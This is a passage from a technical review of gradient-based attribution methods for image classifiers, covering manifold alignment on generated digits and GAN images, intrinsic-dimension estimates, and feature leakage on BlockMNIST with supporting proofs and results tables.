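The 2023 workshop version of the paper states that all three methods improve on the gradient for every dataset. The longer 2022 version also describes the improvement as consistent, but elsewhere reports that SmoothGrad did not improve on the gradient for MNIST32. The more specific statement about MNIST32 seems safer to rely on.

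Averaging gradients over neighbouring inputs removes only the parts that vary between them. In the two-layer network on flat data, the off-manifold part is a sum of frozen random weights over the active hidden units. Even if each point had an unrelated set of active units, containing half of all the units, averaging would leave this part at 71% of its original length. The MNIST32 classifier has a different architecture, so this figure is only a guide.

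*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives a case where averaging gradients doesn't help. The paper constructs a model that agrees with a simpler one on all realistic data, where a certain input variable has no direct effect. Away from the data, the constructed model responds to that variable, and its derivative with respect to the variable is a nonzero constant. Averaging a constant leaves it unchanged, so neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients removes it. In the paper's tests, both methods and the plain gradient gave the variable a nonzero score.

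Peng and colleagues found averaging more useful. They averaged loss gradients over slightly altered copies of generated face images, aiming to cancel the off-manifold noise, and this consistently improved the attacks they studied. The benefit of averaging therefore seems to depend on the network and the number of pixels.

### Alignment over the course of training

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the fraction during training on MNIST32. With the initial random weights, it was no higher than the random baseline. It rose quickly during the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. It did not decline this way with adversarial training.

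The 0.31 therefore depends partly on when training stopped. Two standard classifiers with similar accuracy could have different fractions just because one trained for longer, so a comparison between training methods should show the whole curve or at least match the training time. The decline also shows that fitting the labels better need not improve alignment, consistent with the same authors' theorem about the hypercube curve.

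Bordt and colleagues trained the network on random labels to find out whether the early rise depends on the labels. They switched off dropout, a technique that disables random units during training to limit memorisation, and trained for 3,000 epochs instead of 50. The gradients still reflected some of the manifold's structure, so the network can learn part of it from the images alone.

The weight updates may explain this. In the simple networks trained on flat data, each training example changed a unit's weights by a multiple of the input image, and the label affected only the size and sign of the change. Training on random labels therefore still fills the weights with patterns that occur in digits. Convolutional layers and Adam complicate the calculation, but the updates still depend on the images.

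The later decline is harder to explain. It may be the effect seen on the concentric spheres, where the on-manifold part of the gradient can shrink once the network classifies a whole stretch of the manifold correctly. Only adversarial training also pushes the off-manifold part to shrink, which would explain why the decline doesn't occur with that training. Plotting the lengths of the two parts separately would test this explanation.

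### Enlarging the digits

MNIST256 tests the effect of adding pixels without adding new kinds of variation. Bordt and colleagues extended the decoder with a layer that enlarges each image to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of neighbouring ones. The layer is differentiable, so the tangent space can still be computed exactly. The intrinsic dimension stays at 10 while d rises to 65,536, so the random baseline falls to 0.012.

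The fractions fell for the gradient and all three other methods, and SmoothGrad now improved on the gradient. Bordt and colleagues conjecture that, all else being equal, alignment becomes harder to achieve as √(k/d) falls.

The experiment also replaced the small classifier with ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, and used a higher learning rate. Some of the fall could come from these changes. Training the same architecture on both sizes would separate the effects.

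The conclusion also depends on the measure used. A fraction of 0.1 on MNIST256 would be about eight times the baseline, whereas 0.31 on MNIST32 is about three times. Relative to the baseline, the gradient on the larger images would be more strongly related to the manifold, even though only 1% of its squared length would lie in the tangent space.

Bilinear interpolation is linear, so the enlarged digits all lie in a flat subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. The remaining 64,512 directions, which include checkerboards of single pixels, never occur in the data, much like the unused coordinates in CIRCLES. Larger photographs, by contrast, may contain real detail that smaller ones lack, so their intrinsic dimension may grow as well.

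### What people see in the two parts

Bordt and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people notice the difference between on-manifold and off-manifold directions. They recruited 30 students by email, most of them without experience in machine learning. In each trial, a student saw two images and either chose one or said the two were similar.

| Comparison | Trials | Chose the less aligned image | Chose the more aligned image | Similar |
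|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold and on-manifold parts of an attribution, MNIST32 | 600 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Two attributions of the same digit, MNIST32 | 600 | 143 | 315 | 142 |
| Gradient and Input × Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 36 | 217 | 47 |

For the digits, the students judged which image was "more structured". The instructions showed scattered red and blue dots as an example of an unstructured image and a letter A as an example of a structured one. For CIFAR-10, whose tangent spaces Bordt and colleagues had to estimate, the students judged which image better highlighted the object.

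The unanimous result, 580 to 0, mostly reflects the decoder. Every vector in the tangent space is a combination of the same ten pictures, each showing how the strokes move or change as one latent number varies, so it looks structured whichever classifier supplied the gradient. The off-manifold part of a gradient comes from the other 1,014 dimensions and usually looks like static.

The comparison of complete attributions is more informative. The two groups' average fractions were close, at 0.38 and 0.32. When students expressed a preference, they chose the image from the better-aligned group in 69% of trials. But the images came from different attribution methods, and those that multiply the gradient by the digit leave the digit's outline in the image. Students may have responded to this outline rather than to better alignment. Comparing plain gradients from a standard and a robust classifier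 would avoid this problem.

Both versions of the paper report the same counts but describe them differently. The 2022 version concludes that people find better-aligned attributions more "structured and explanatory", while the 2023 version calls them "perceptually-aligned". The students who looked at digits answered a question about structure, so the MNIST32 results don't support the claim that the images explained a prediction or the claim that they showed a meaningful change.

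### A random tangent direction also looks structured

Bordt and colleagues themselves show by counterexample that alignment does not prove an explanation is good. A random direction in the tangent space, presented as an attribution, has a fraction of 1 and looks structured, but it has nothing to do with the classifier. It therefore fails a standard check, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and requires the explanation to change. They conclude that alignment is at most a necessary condition, and that an explanation must also depend on the model.

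Another of their experiments shows how well one can do on these digits without consulting the model. It uses remove and retrain (ROAR), which deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall counts as evidence that the method found important pixels. Input × Gradient did best among the attribution methods.

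Bordt and colleagues then ranked the pixels using only the tangent space. For each pixel, they took the direction that changes that pixel alone and computed the fraction of it that lies in the tangent space. This ranking did better than every attribution method, even though it doesn't use the classifier. It finds the pixels where digits vary, and on MNIST32 those are also the pixels that distinguish one digit from another, because each image contains only a digit. They point out that the ranking would fail on images that also contain irrelevant objects.

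Input × Gradient had the highest fraction and the best pixel ranking. Both results are weaker evidence than they appear, because multiplying by the image could produce them by concentrating the attribution on the strokes.

### Repetitions and later use

Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times, each time training a new autoencoder, labeller and classifier and generating a new dataset. In nine runs, the attribution methods ranked the same as in the original experiment. In the remaining run, no method appeared to improve on the plain gradient. The ranking is therefore fairly stable across random seeds, though all ten runs used the same source digits and the same procedure.

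The shorter 2023 version repeats the mean fractions of 0.31, 0.40 and 0.68 but leaves out the replications, the training curves and the ROAR experiment. Someone who reads only this version would miss that alignment falls late in training and that one replication gave a different result.

Later datasets of known geometry do not always use a decoder. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* describes exact geometric ground truth as still missing in 2026. A differentiable decoder does supply exact tangent spaces, but its latent numbers usually have no simple meaning. The paper's own image families vary by named factors. In one family, dSprites, squares, ellipses and hearts vary in scale, orientation and position. The error in its estimated tangent directions shrinks with the square of the grid spacing. With k = 4 and d = 4096, a gradient measurement on dSprites would have a baseline of 0.03.

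Peng and colleagues computed the same fraction for generators of face images in 2025. The loss gradients of standard classifiers scored only slightly above the random baseline, a much weaker result than on the generated digits.

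## Photo-like images from a fixed generative network

The MNIST32 decoder generates each digit from only ten numbers. Photographs vary in many more ways, so a network that generates them needs a longer code, which weakens the test. If the code has a quarter as many numbers as the image, the projection of a random direction onto the tangent space already has about half that direction's length. For this reason, Bordt and colleagues gave up on generated data for photographs and estimated the tangent spaces instead.

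Their objection concerns variational autoencoders, but generative adversarial networks (GANs) have produced realistic pictures from much shorter codes. The table gives the random baseline for three GANs, assuming that every latent number has its own effect on the image.

| Generator | Latent numbers | Image coordinates | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, 128 by 128 pixels | 128 | 49,152 | 0.051 |
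| StyleGAN, 1024 by 1024 pixels | 512 | 3,145,728 | 0.013 |
| StyleGAN-XL, 256 by 256 pixels | 64 | 196,608 | 0.018 |

All three baselines are below the 0.10 of MNIST32. StyleGAN-XL covers all of ImageNet. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) shortened its code from 512 numbers to 64 because an earlier estimate had put ImageNet's intrinsic dimension at around 40. Its images would still be an awkward test set for classifiers, because pretrained classifiers helped to train the generator and so helped to shape the manifold.

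A short code also limits which images a generator can reproduce exactly. Feng, Zhao and Zha (2020) proved in *Understanding Noise Injection in GANs* that if a generator's manifold has fewer dimensions than the manifold of real images, then either the generator is infinitely steep somewhere or a real image has probability zero of having an exact code. So photographs will generally lie off the manifold of a well-behaved GAN, and a dataset with exact tangent spaces has to use the generator's own images instead.

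### The dimension that a generator really uses

As with Squiggles, the true k can be much smaller than the length of the code.

StyleGAN works in two stages. A mapping network turns the latent code into a style code, also 512 numbers long, and a synthesis network draws the image from the style code. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, computed the Jacobian of the mapping network in StyleGAN2, a later version. The 150th singular value was about 0.005 times the largest, and the smallest was about a billionth of the largest. Their method for separating meaningful directions from negligible ones discards up to 90% of the 512 directions, leaving as few as about 50. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, the baseline is 0.013 for 512 directions and 0.004 for 50.

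The cutoff matters because orthonormalising the Jacobian's columns gives a direction that makes no visible change the same weight as one that turns a face to the side. The cutoff should apply to the Jacobian of the whole generator, since the synthesis network may amplify some of the weak directions.

StyleGAN also adds random noise to the features in each layer. Feng and colleagues found that this noise mostly affects fine detail such as hair, parts of the background and outlines. If the noise varies from image to image, it counts as part of the code. One independent random number per pixel in the last layer would add as many as a million directions and could raise the baseline from 0.013 to 0.58. Keeping k small therefore requires using the same noise for every image in the dataset.

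### On-Manifold ImageNet

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built a dataset of photo-like images with known codes. They selected 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories and trained a StyleGAN on the training set. For each photograph x, they then searched for the style code w that minimises

LPIPS(g(w), x) + ‖g(w) − x‖₁,

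where g is the synthesis network. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the features of a trained network, and the second term adds up the absolute pixel differences. The dataset stores the code w, the generated image g(w), the original photograph and its label.

The labels in On-Manifold ImageNet describe the original photographs, and the object may no longer be recognisable in the generated images that replace them. Some classification errors on this dataset may therefore come from the data rather than the classifier. For MNIST32, by contrast, a network labelled the generated images themselves.

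The manifold consists of every image the synthesis network can produce from any style code, including codes that the mapping network would hardly ever produce. Choi and colleagues' figure of about 50 directions therefore doesn't apply, and k could be as high as the length of the style code. Lin and colleagues don't give this length or the image size. With a style code of 512 numbers and images of 256 by 256 pixels, the baseline would be 0.051. They also don't explain how they handled the noise in each layer, but their formulas treat the image as a function of the style code alone, which requires fixed noise.

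They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, in several ways. Attacks on the pixels could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, and attacks on the code could change each entry of w by up to 0.02. The table shows accuracy under 50-step attacks on the generated test images. The last column gives accuracy on the original photographs without an attack.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Code attack | Original photographs |
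|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 67.21% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 71.08% |
| Adversarial, on code, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 79.15% |
| Adversarial, on code, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 73.88% |
| Adversarial, on both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 74.72% |

As on MNIST, each kind of adversarial training protected mainly against its own attack. Adversarial training on the code also improved accuracy on unattacked images, as it did on FONTS. The pixel-attack results also held on the original photographs. Under that attack, the network trained on pixels kept 37.32% accuracy, the one trained on both kept 34.63%, and the other three stayed below 0.4%.

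The ordinary network did far worse under the code attack than the Squiggles network, whose accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The Squiggles network may have done better because it saw about 66 million images, nearly a thousand times as many, and because its curves can move in far fewer directions. Lin and colleagues also kept the original label after each attack, whereas the Squiggles program recomputed it, so some of their "errors" could be images whose content had changed. A change of 0.02 per entry seems too small for that to happen often, but the paper doesn't report how much this changes the pixels.

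Whatever the explanation, a standard classifier's sensitivity along the manifold can't be assumed to be harmless on photo-like data.

### What On-Manifold ImageNet could show about gradients

Lin and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gradient lies in the tangent space. Their accuracies can't substitute for that measurement, because the code attack depends on both the classifier and how strongly the generator stretches each direction.

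The dataset contains everything needed to compute the fraction for each training method in the table. Adversarial training on pixels should raise the fraction, as it did on MNIST32. Training on the code should lower it, because attacks on the code act only through the on-manifold part of the gradient, so the training doesn't penalize the rest. One result in the paper fits this expectation. Under a single-step pixel attack, the networks trained on the code kept 17% and 22% accuracy, compared with 3% for the ordinary network, but the iterated attack reduced their accuracy to almost zero, so they evidently remained sensitive to off-manifold changes.

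The stored photographs would also allow a classifier's gradient at each photograph to be compared with its gradient at the generated replacement. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the exact measurement is probably informative about the photograph too, but probably not if the directions differ widely.

### BigGAN images with a capped code

On-Manifold ImageNet has one fixed k. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) varied the dimension of photo-like images from BigGAN by setting most of its 128 latent numbers to zero and drawing the rest at random. They kept the class fixed, using for example only basenji, a breed of dog.

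If ten of the generator's inputs are free to vary, its Jacobian has ten columns, so the dimension k of the image manifold is at most ten. BigGAN is built from linear maps, shifts and ReLUs, none of which can increase the dimension. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* notes that even if all ten columns are independent, the result is only an "immersed" manifold, which may cross itself. Two codes can then give the same image with different tangent spaces, so a dataset should store the code along with the image.

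Pope and colleagues built these images to test a method for estimating k from data alone. For each image, let Tⱼ be the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour. With n neighbours, the estimate is

1 / average of log(Tₙ / Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, n − 1.

For a whole dataset, the method averages the logarithms before taking the reciprocal. It assumes that the number of images within a distance r grows like rᵏ, so when k is large, most neighbours are almost equally far away and the logarithms are small. For k = 10 they average 0.1, so a typical neighbour is about 90% as far away as the n-th.

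The table shows their estimates from 10,000 basenji images.

| Free latent numbers | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

The estimates are roughly right for up to 16 free numbers, although some are higher than the true dimension can be. Above 16 they level off, and going from 64 to 128 doesn't change them. Either the additional numbers hardly affect BigGAN's images of this class, or the method can't detect their effect with 10,000 images.

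Another experiment in the paper makes the second explanation plausible. Pope and colleagues added random noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which makes the true dimension at least 256, and got estimates between 20 and 28. They attribute such low estimates to too few samples and to the noise being small compared with the other variation. An estimate of about 30 is therefore compatible with a much larger k. Computing the rank of BigGAN's Jacobian would settle the question for the generated dogs, but the same check isn't possible for photographs.

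The method can also overestimate the dimension. Pope and colleagues applied it to versions of FONTS with up to four kinds of transformation, which together have at most six continuous parameters. With all four, the estimates ranged from 6.1 to 9.4 depending on n. Without any transformations, FONTS is a finite collection of letters and has dimension zero, but the estimates were still 1.8 to 3.2. Three other estimators did worse on basenji images with ten free numbers. Two gave estimates that were far too high, and one gave estimates that were far too low.

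### What changing the dimension did to learning

Pope and colleagues then trained networks to tell basenjis from beagles in generated images with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free latent numbers, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks needed more training images to reach a given test error when more latent numbers were free. With all 128 free, changing the image size from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels had little or no effect. They conclude that how well a network generalises depends on the intrinsic dimension, not the ambient dimension.

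The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is narrow, because they resized the images by copying or dropping pixels. Like the enlarged digits of MNIST256, the larger images have more coordinates but no more detail than the generator's output. The first half is confounded because freeing more latent numbers makes the dogs more varied as well as raising the dimension. Scaling the free numbers down to keep the total variation constant would separate the two effects.

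These experiments measured test error rather than gradients, but the same images would suit a gradient experiment. After the fractions fell on the enlarged digits, Bordt and colleagues conjectured that alignment becomes harder as √(k/d) falls. One could test this with capped BigGAN images by changing k instead of d, keeping the network and image size fixed. At 32 by 32 pixels, the baseline would be at most 0.07 with 16 free numbers and at most 0.20 with 128.

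BigGAN takes the class as a separate input, so basenjis and beagles lie on two different manifolds, which would complicate the interpretation. Two manifolds of at most 128 dimensions usually do not intersect in a 3,072-dimensional space. This case therefore resembles the concentric spheres, where an ideal gradient may leave the manifold. In On-Manifold ImageNet, by contrast, one synthesis network generates images of all ten categories from one continuous space of codes, so the classes share a connected manifold.

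### Why diffusion models need a different approach

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, a standard model subtracts its estimate of the noise from the noisy image, so the noise has as many coordinates as the image. If the steps add no randomness, the whole procedure is a function from d numbers to d numbers, and its Jacobian has full rank unless some directions collapse completely. With full rank, every direction counts as tangent, even one that the model shrinks to a thousandth of its length, so the fraction of the gradient that is tangent is always 1.

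Any low-dimensional structure shows up only in the sizes of the singular values. Counting the large ones requires a threshold, and the count depends on the threshold's purpose. Two papers count differently, and neither method gives an exact tangent space. *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing* (2023) counts the directions that vary noticeably more than the added noise, and its estimated dimension rises as the noise is removed. *GeoEdit* (2026) counts the principal components needed to describe a set of samples, and its estimate falls as the noise is removed. These results are compatible because heavy noise hides the image's own variation from the first count and adds variation to the second.

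Latent diffusion models run the same procedure on the code of an autoencoder and decode the result, so k can't exceed the length of that code. An autoencoder that shrinks each side of a colour image eightfold and stores 16 numbers at each position has a code one-twelfth as long as the image, so the baseline can still be as high as 0.29.

Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, study the Jacobians of two such models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They call the full Jacobian computationally intractable, so they change the input slightly along a few random directions and record how the output changes. They examine the generators, not classifiers trained on the samples. Projecting a classifier's gradient onto the span of these few output changes would give only a lower limit on the fraction of the gradient that lies in the tangent space.

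They also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a distilled version trained to reproduce the original model's results in fewer steps. With fewer steps, the generator takes less computation to differentiate, but the two models have the same architecture, so the noise input is no shorter. A generator distilled to a single step would have the same problem if it kept the full noise input.

Pope and colleagues' cap offers a way around this. One could fix the prompt, draw the noise once at random, and then vary it along only 50 chosen directions. Every image would lie on a manifold of at most 50 dimensions, and Liang and colleagues' method, applied to those 50 directions, would approximate the manifold's whole tangent space. The images would vary less than the model's usual output but would be just as realistic.

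## Images with the informative part planted in a known place

A gradient can lie entirely on the data manifold and still highlight the wrong part of an image, such as the grass behind a dog. Detecting this error requires knowing which pixels determine the label, but it doesn't require knowing the tangent space.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that pixels with larger gradient entries matter more to the prediction. Their retraining test on natural images suggested that standard models often violate this assumption, but nobody knows for certain which pixels of a natural image a model uses. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset where the designer decides which pixels carry the label.

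### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and this digit is the label. The null block contains a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, regardless of the label. The signal block is placed at random on the top or bottom. Shah and colleagues chose this design because objects in photographs also appear in different places and share simple patterns, such as edges, with their backgrounds.

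The null block contains the same patch in every image, so no small realistic change affects it. Any part of the gradient that falls there is off-manifold. If 30% of a gradient's squared length falls in the null block, at least 30% of the squared length is off-manifold. The total could be higher, because the part in the signal block may also point off the manifold of digits, which is unknown.

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected and ResNet-18 networks, both normally and adversarially. Networks trained either way classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero almost never changed the predicted class, so they concluded that the networks relied only on the digit.

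The gradients of the standard networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. The same difference appeared with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues suspected that standard gradients highlight the null block because other images have a digit there. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image highlights places that are informative only in other images.

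"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" tested the idea with BlockMNIST-Top, which has the same blocks but always puts the digit on top. The gradients of standard networks trained on this version highlighted only the digit. The null block is the same in both datasets, so its lines can't explain why the gradients on BlockMNIST highlight it.

Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top had hardly learned to recognise a digit at the bottom. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit there, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Convolutional networks can treat positions differently even though they apply the same filters everywhere, because the final layers of a ResNet take in a large part of the image and such networks can use the image's edges to tell one place from another. The gradient was thus small at the bottom, where even a whole digit had little effect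 on the prediction.

To measure leakage, Shah and colleagues ranked all pixels by the size of their gradient entries, took the top k per cent and computed the fraction that lay in the null block. A random ranking would put half of them there. Their curves show a much higher fraction for standard networks than for robust ones, and a higher fraction for standard networks trained on BlockMNIST than for those trained on BlockMNIST-Top. The measure counts pixels without weighting them by gradient size, so it can't show what share of the gradient's length is off-manifold.

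On BlockMNIST, a digit can appear in either position, so training changes the weights for both. Leakage therefore has a different cause from the off-manifold gradient on flat data, which comes from initial weights that training leaves unchanged.

Shah and colleagues also tested on four collections of natural images whether leftover initial weights explain poor gradients. The gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them, which suggests that initialisation matters little for these images. This is compatible with the results on flat data, because natural images aren't confined to a flat subspace and the training used weight decay.

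### Leakage in other attribution methods

Five other attribution methods also highlighted both blocks on standard networks:

- Integrated Gradients
- SmoothGrad, with three noise levels
- guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every layer while computing the gradient
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer
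- occlusion, which covers a small square of the image and records how the score changes

These methods highlighted only the digit on standard networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top and on robust networks trained on BlockMNIST. The exception was layer-wise relevance propagation, which still highlighted the patch when Shah and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18. It sometimes highlighted only the patch on the standard ResNet-18 trained on BlockMNIST.

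The occlusion result is the most informative because occlusion doesn't use a gradient. Covering part of the null block changed the standard networks' scores, although blanking the whole block hardly ever changed the predicted class. These results are compatible because a score can change without changing the predicted class. The null block therefore influences the score, but the published heat maps don't show how much.

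### A dataset with ten coordinates

Shah and colleagues then simplified BlockMNIST enough to prove that leakage occurs. Each example has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. For example, (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the label −1. The first five coordinates correspond to places where a digit can appear, and the last five to places where one never does.

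The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width with the largest possible margin, as in the theorem about the hypercube curve. Shah and colleagues prove that one such network has a gradient that is equally large on the first five coordinates and zero on the last five, so the gradient doesn't distinguish the coordinate that holds the label from the other four that could have held it.

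They prove this for blocks of any size and allow some noise in every block. With ten blocks, the length of the noise in each must be less than 1% of the signal's length.

For the ten coordinates without noise, the network's score is, up to a constant factor,

f(x) = max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

This is the function that Bordt and colleagues found on the hypercube curve, with s in place of x₁ and 1 in place of ε. In every example s equals the label, so the score has the correct sign. Raising any of the first five coordinates raises s by the same amount, so the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). (Each example lies exactly at the kink of one of the two ReLUs, so the gradient's length depends on convention, but its direction doesn't.)

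### Why the largest margin requires leakage

In this small case, a short calculation shows that no other network has a larger margin. Let a hidden unit have input weights r₁ to r₁₀, bias b and output weight w, whose squares add up to 1. There are ten possible examples, one for each combination of place and label. Multiply the unit's output by the label and average over all ten:

(w/10) × the sum over i = 1, …, 5 of [max(0, rᵢ + b) − max(0, −rᵢ + b)].

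1. The size of each bracket is at most 2|rᵢ| and also at most |rᵢ| + |b|. It is therefore at most two thirds of the first bound plus one third of the second, which is (5|rᵢ| + |b|)/3.
2. Adding the five brackets gives at most 5/3 times (|r₁| + … + |r₅| + |b|).
3. The squares of these six numbers add up to at most 1 − w², so the numbers themselves add up to at most √6 × √(1 − w²).
4. The unit's average is therefore at most (√6/6) × |w|√(1 − w²). Since |w|√(1 − w²) is never more than ½, the limit is √6/12 ≈ 0.204.

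The network's output is a weighted average of its units' outputs, so the same limit applies to the whole network. The margin is the smallest of the ten examples' values and can't exceed their average, so no network has a margin above 0.204.

To reach this limit, a unit must have weights of equal magnitude on all five possible places and zero weight on the other coordinates. There are two kinds of such unit. One has five positive weights and a positive output weight, and the other has all six signs reversed. Both have a positive bias. Combining the two in equal amounts gives the score f above, with a margin of exactly 0.204. The theorem is only that such a network exists, but here no other network reaches the maximum.

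A network could avoid leakage by using separate units for separate places. The same calculation gives such a network a margin of at most 0.071, because each unit contributes to only a fifth of the examples. Sharing units across places gives a larger margin but causes the leakage.

Shah and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units on these data. It classified every test example correctly, and its gradient had about the same size on all five possible places, as the theorem predicts. A linear model was also perfectly accurate, but its gradient is the same for every input, so it can't single out the occupied place. The ReLU network could have learned to single it out, but with ordinary training it didn't.

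### Why adversarial training removes it here

When Shah and colleagues trained the same architecture against perturbations of up to 0.35 per coordinate, its gradient highlighted only the occupied place.

The shared score f fails under such an attack. For an input with a 1 in the first coordinate, s = 1. Lowering each of the first five coordinates by 0.35 gives s = 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, so the predicted label is wrong. Any perturbation above 0.2 per coordinate is enough. A network can still separate the classes after the attack, but only if it ignores small values, because the occupied coordinate is at least 0.65 in size and the others are at most 0.35.

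Shah and colleagues propose a network that does this. Up to a constant factor, its score is the sum over the first five coordinates of

max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1).

Each term is zero when xᵢ is between −1/3 and 1/3. On a clean example, four of the five places have values in this range, so only the occupied place contributes to the gradient.

They proved that this network's gradient singles out the occupied place, but only conjectured that the network has the largest margin under attack. As partial support for the conjecture, they adversarially trained a network with 50,000 hidden units. Most of its biases were negative, which is necessary for units to ignore small values, and units that responded mainly to one coordinate had large output weights.

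The conjecture can't be right as stated, because it concerns perturbations close to 0.5 and the proposed network already fails above 0.4. With a perturbation of 0.45, the occupied place contributes 3 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.65, while the other four can contribute −0.35 each, for a total of −0.75. Raising the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2 fixes this for every perturbation below 0.5, and the gradient still singles out the occupied place, so the general explanation is still plausible.

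### How much leakage remains on BlockMNIST

Later work has measured leakage with Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) takes the length of the attribution within the null block and averages it over images. The table also shows accuracy under a 20-step attack that limits the change to each pixel.

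| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 0.00% | 99.12% |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 3.461 | 21.14% | 94.56% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 0.00% | 99.02% |
| Adversarial, iterated attack | 2.313 | 28.05% | 98.97% |

Adversarial training with an iterated attack reduced leakage by 37%, much less than one would expect from the 2021 pictures of robust gradients. The gradient penalty made the network more robust but reduced leakage by only 5%. The paper concludes that adversarial robustness isn't enough to suppress leakage.

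The gradient penalty result also bears on Srinivas and colleagues' argument that such a penalty should first shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient, which the network doesn't need to fit the data. On BlockMNIST, the leaked part is off-manifold, but the weights that produce it in one image help to recognise the digit in another. To remove the leakage, the network must therefore treat the two kinds of image differently, and a gradient penalty may not be enough to make it do so.

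The measure doesn't compare the attribution in the null block with that in the signal block, so a network whose scores are smaller overall would appear to leak less even if the same proportion of its attribution fell in the null block. Dividing the measure by the length of the whole attribution would make the networks comparable.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) measures leakage the same way and finds a similar value, 3.597, for an ordinary network. Editing selected layers using one cleaned image reduced leakage to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%. The paper doesn't measure plain gradients or include an adversarially trained network in this comparison, so the comparison of plain gradients on BlockMNIST still seems to rest on the 2021 experiments.

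### Is leakage an error?

A digit appearing in the null block should change the output, so one could argue that the leaked gradient is correct.

The distinction between what the output is sensitive to and what a prediction depends on is older than BlockMNIST. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) argues that gradients don't reflect the importance of a feature. In one example, a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera, both before and after part of the image was removed.

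Shah and colleagues raise the objection themselves and accept that standard gradients include the effect of hypothetical changes to the null block, which seems natural in hindsight. They reply that people use attributions to find out which parts of the given image mattered. Someone who sees a highlighted null block is likely to conclude that the block influenced the prediction.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* treats leakage as evidence that the network relies on the patch. The blanking test contradicts the strong version of this claim, because removing the patch hardly ever changes the predicted class. The occlusion results support a weaker version, that the patch affects the score.

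The ten-coordinate example shows which part of the objection is right. The input starts with a 1 in the first coordinate, and we then add a contradictory signal, −t, in the second. The table gives the score as a share of its original value, for the shared network and the network with a threshold of 1/3.

| Strength t of the contradictory signal | Shared network | Network with threshold |
|---|---|---|
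| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks respond the same way to a full contradictory signal, but only the shared network responds to a faint one. A classifier can therefore take account of a second digit without having a leaky gradient. The leaked gradient correctly describes how the standard network responds to faint signals, but it doesn't show which parts of the image produced the prediction.

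The blanking test can't detect this kind of sensitivity. In the ten-coordinate example, the unoccupied places are already zero, so blanking them changes nothing, even though the gradient there is as large as at the occupied place. On BlockMNIST, a better test would be to add a faint 1 to the null block of an image of a 0, brighten it step by step, and compare how the scores of standard and robust networks change.

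On the small dataset, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients (with zero as the reference) give the unoccupied coordinates no credit, because both multiply by the input, which is zero there. They can still leak on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines. The small dataset therefore explains leakage in plain gradients better than in these two methods.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal if the rest of the image is statistically independent of the label. If every coordinate of the ten-coordinate data has a little normally distributed noise, the unoccupied places are almost but not exactly independent of the label, because large noise could occasionally hide the real signal or look like a signal elsewhere. Even an ideal classifier's gradient may therefore fall slightly outside the signal.

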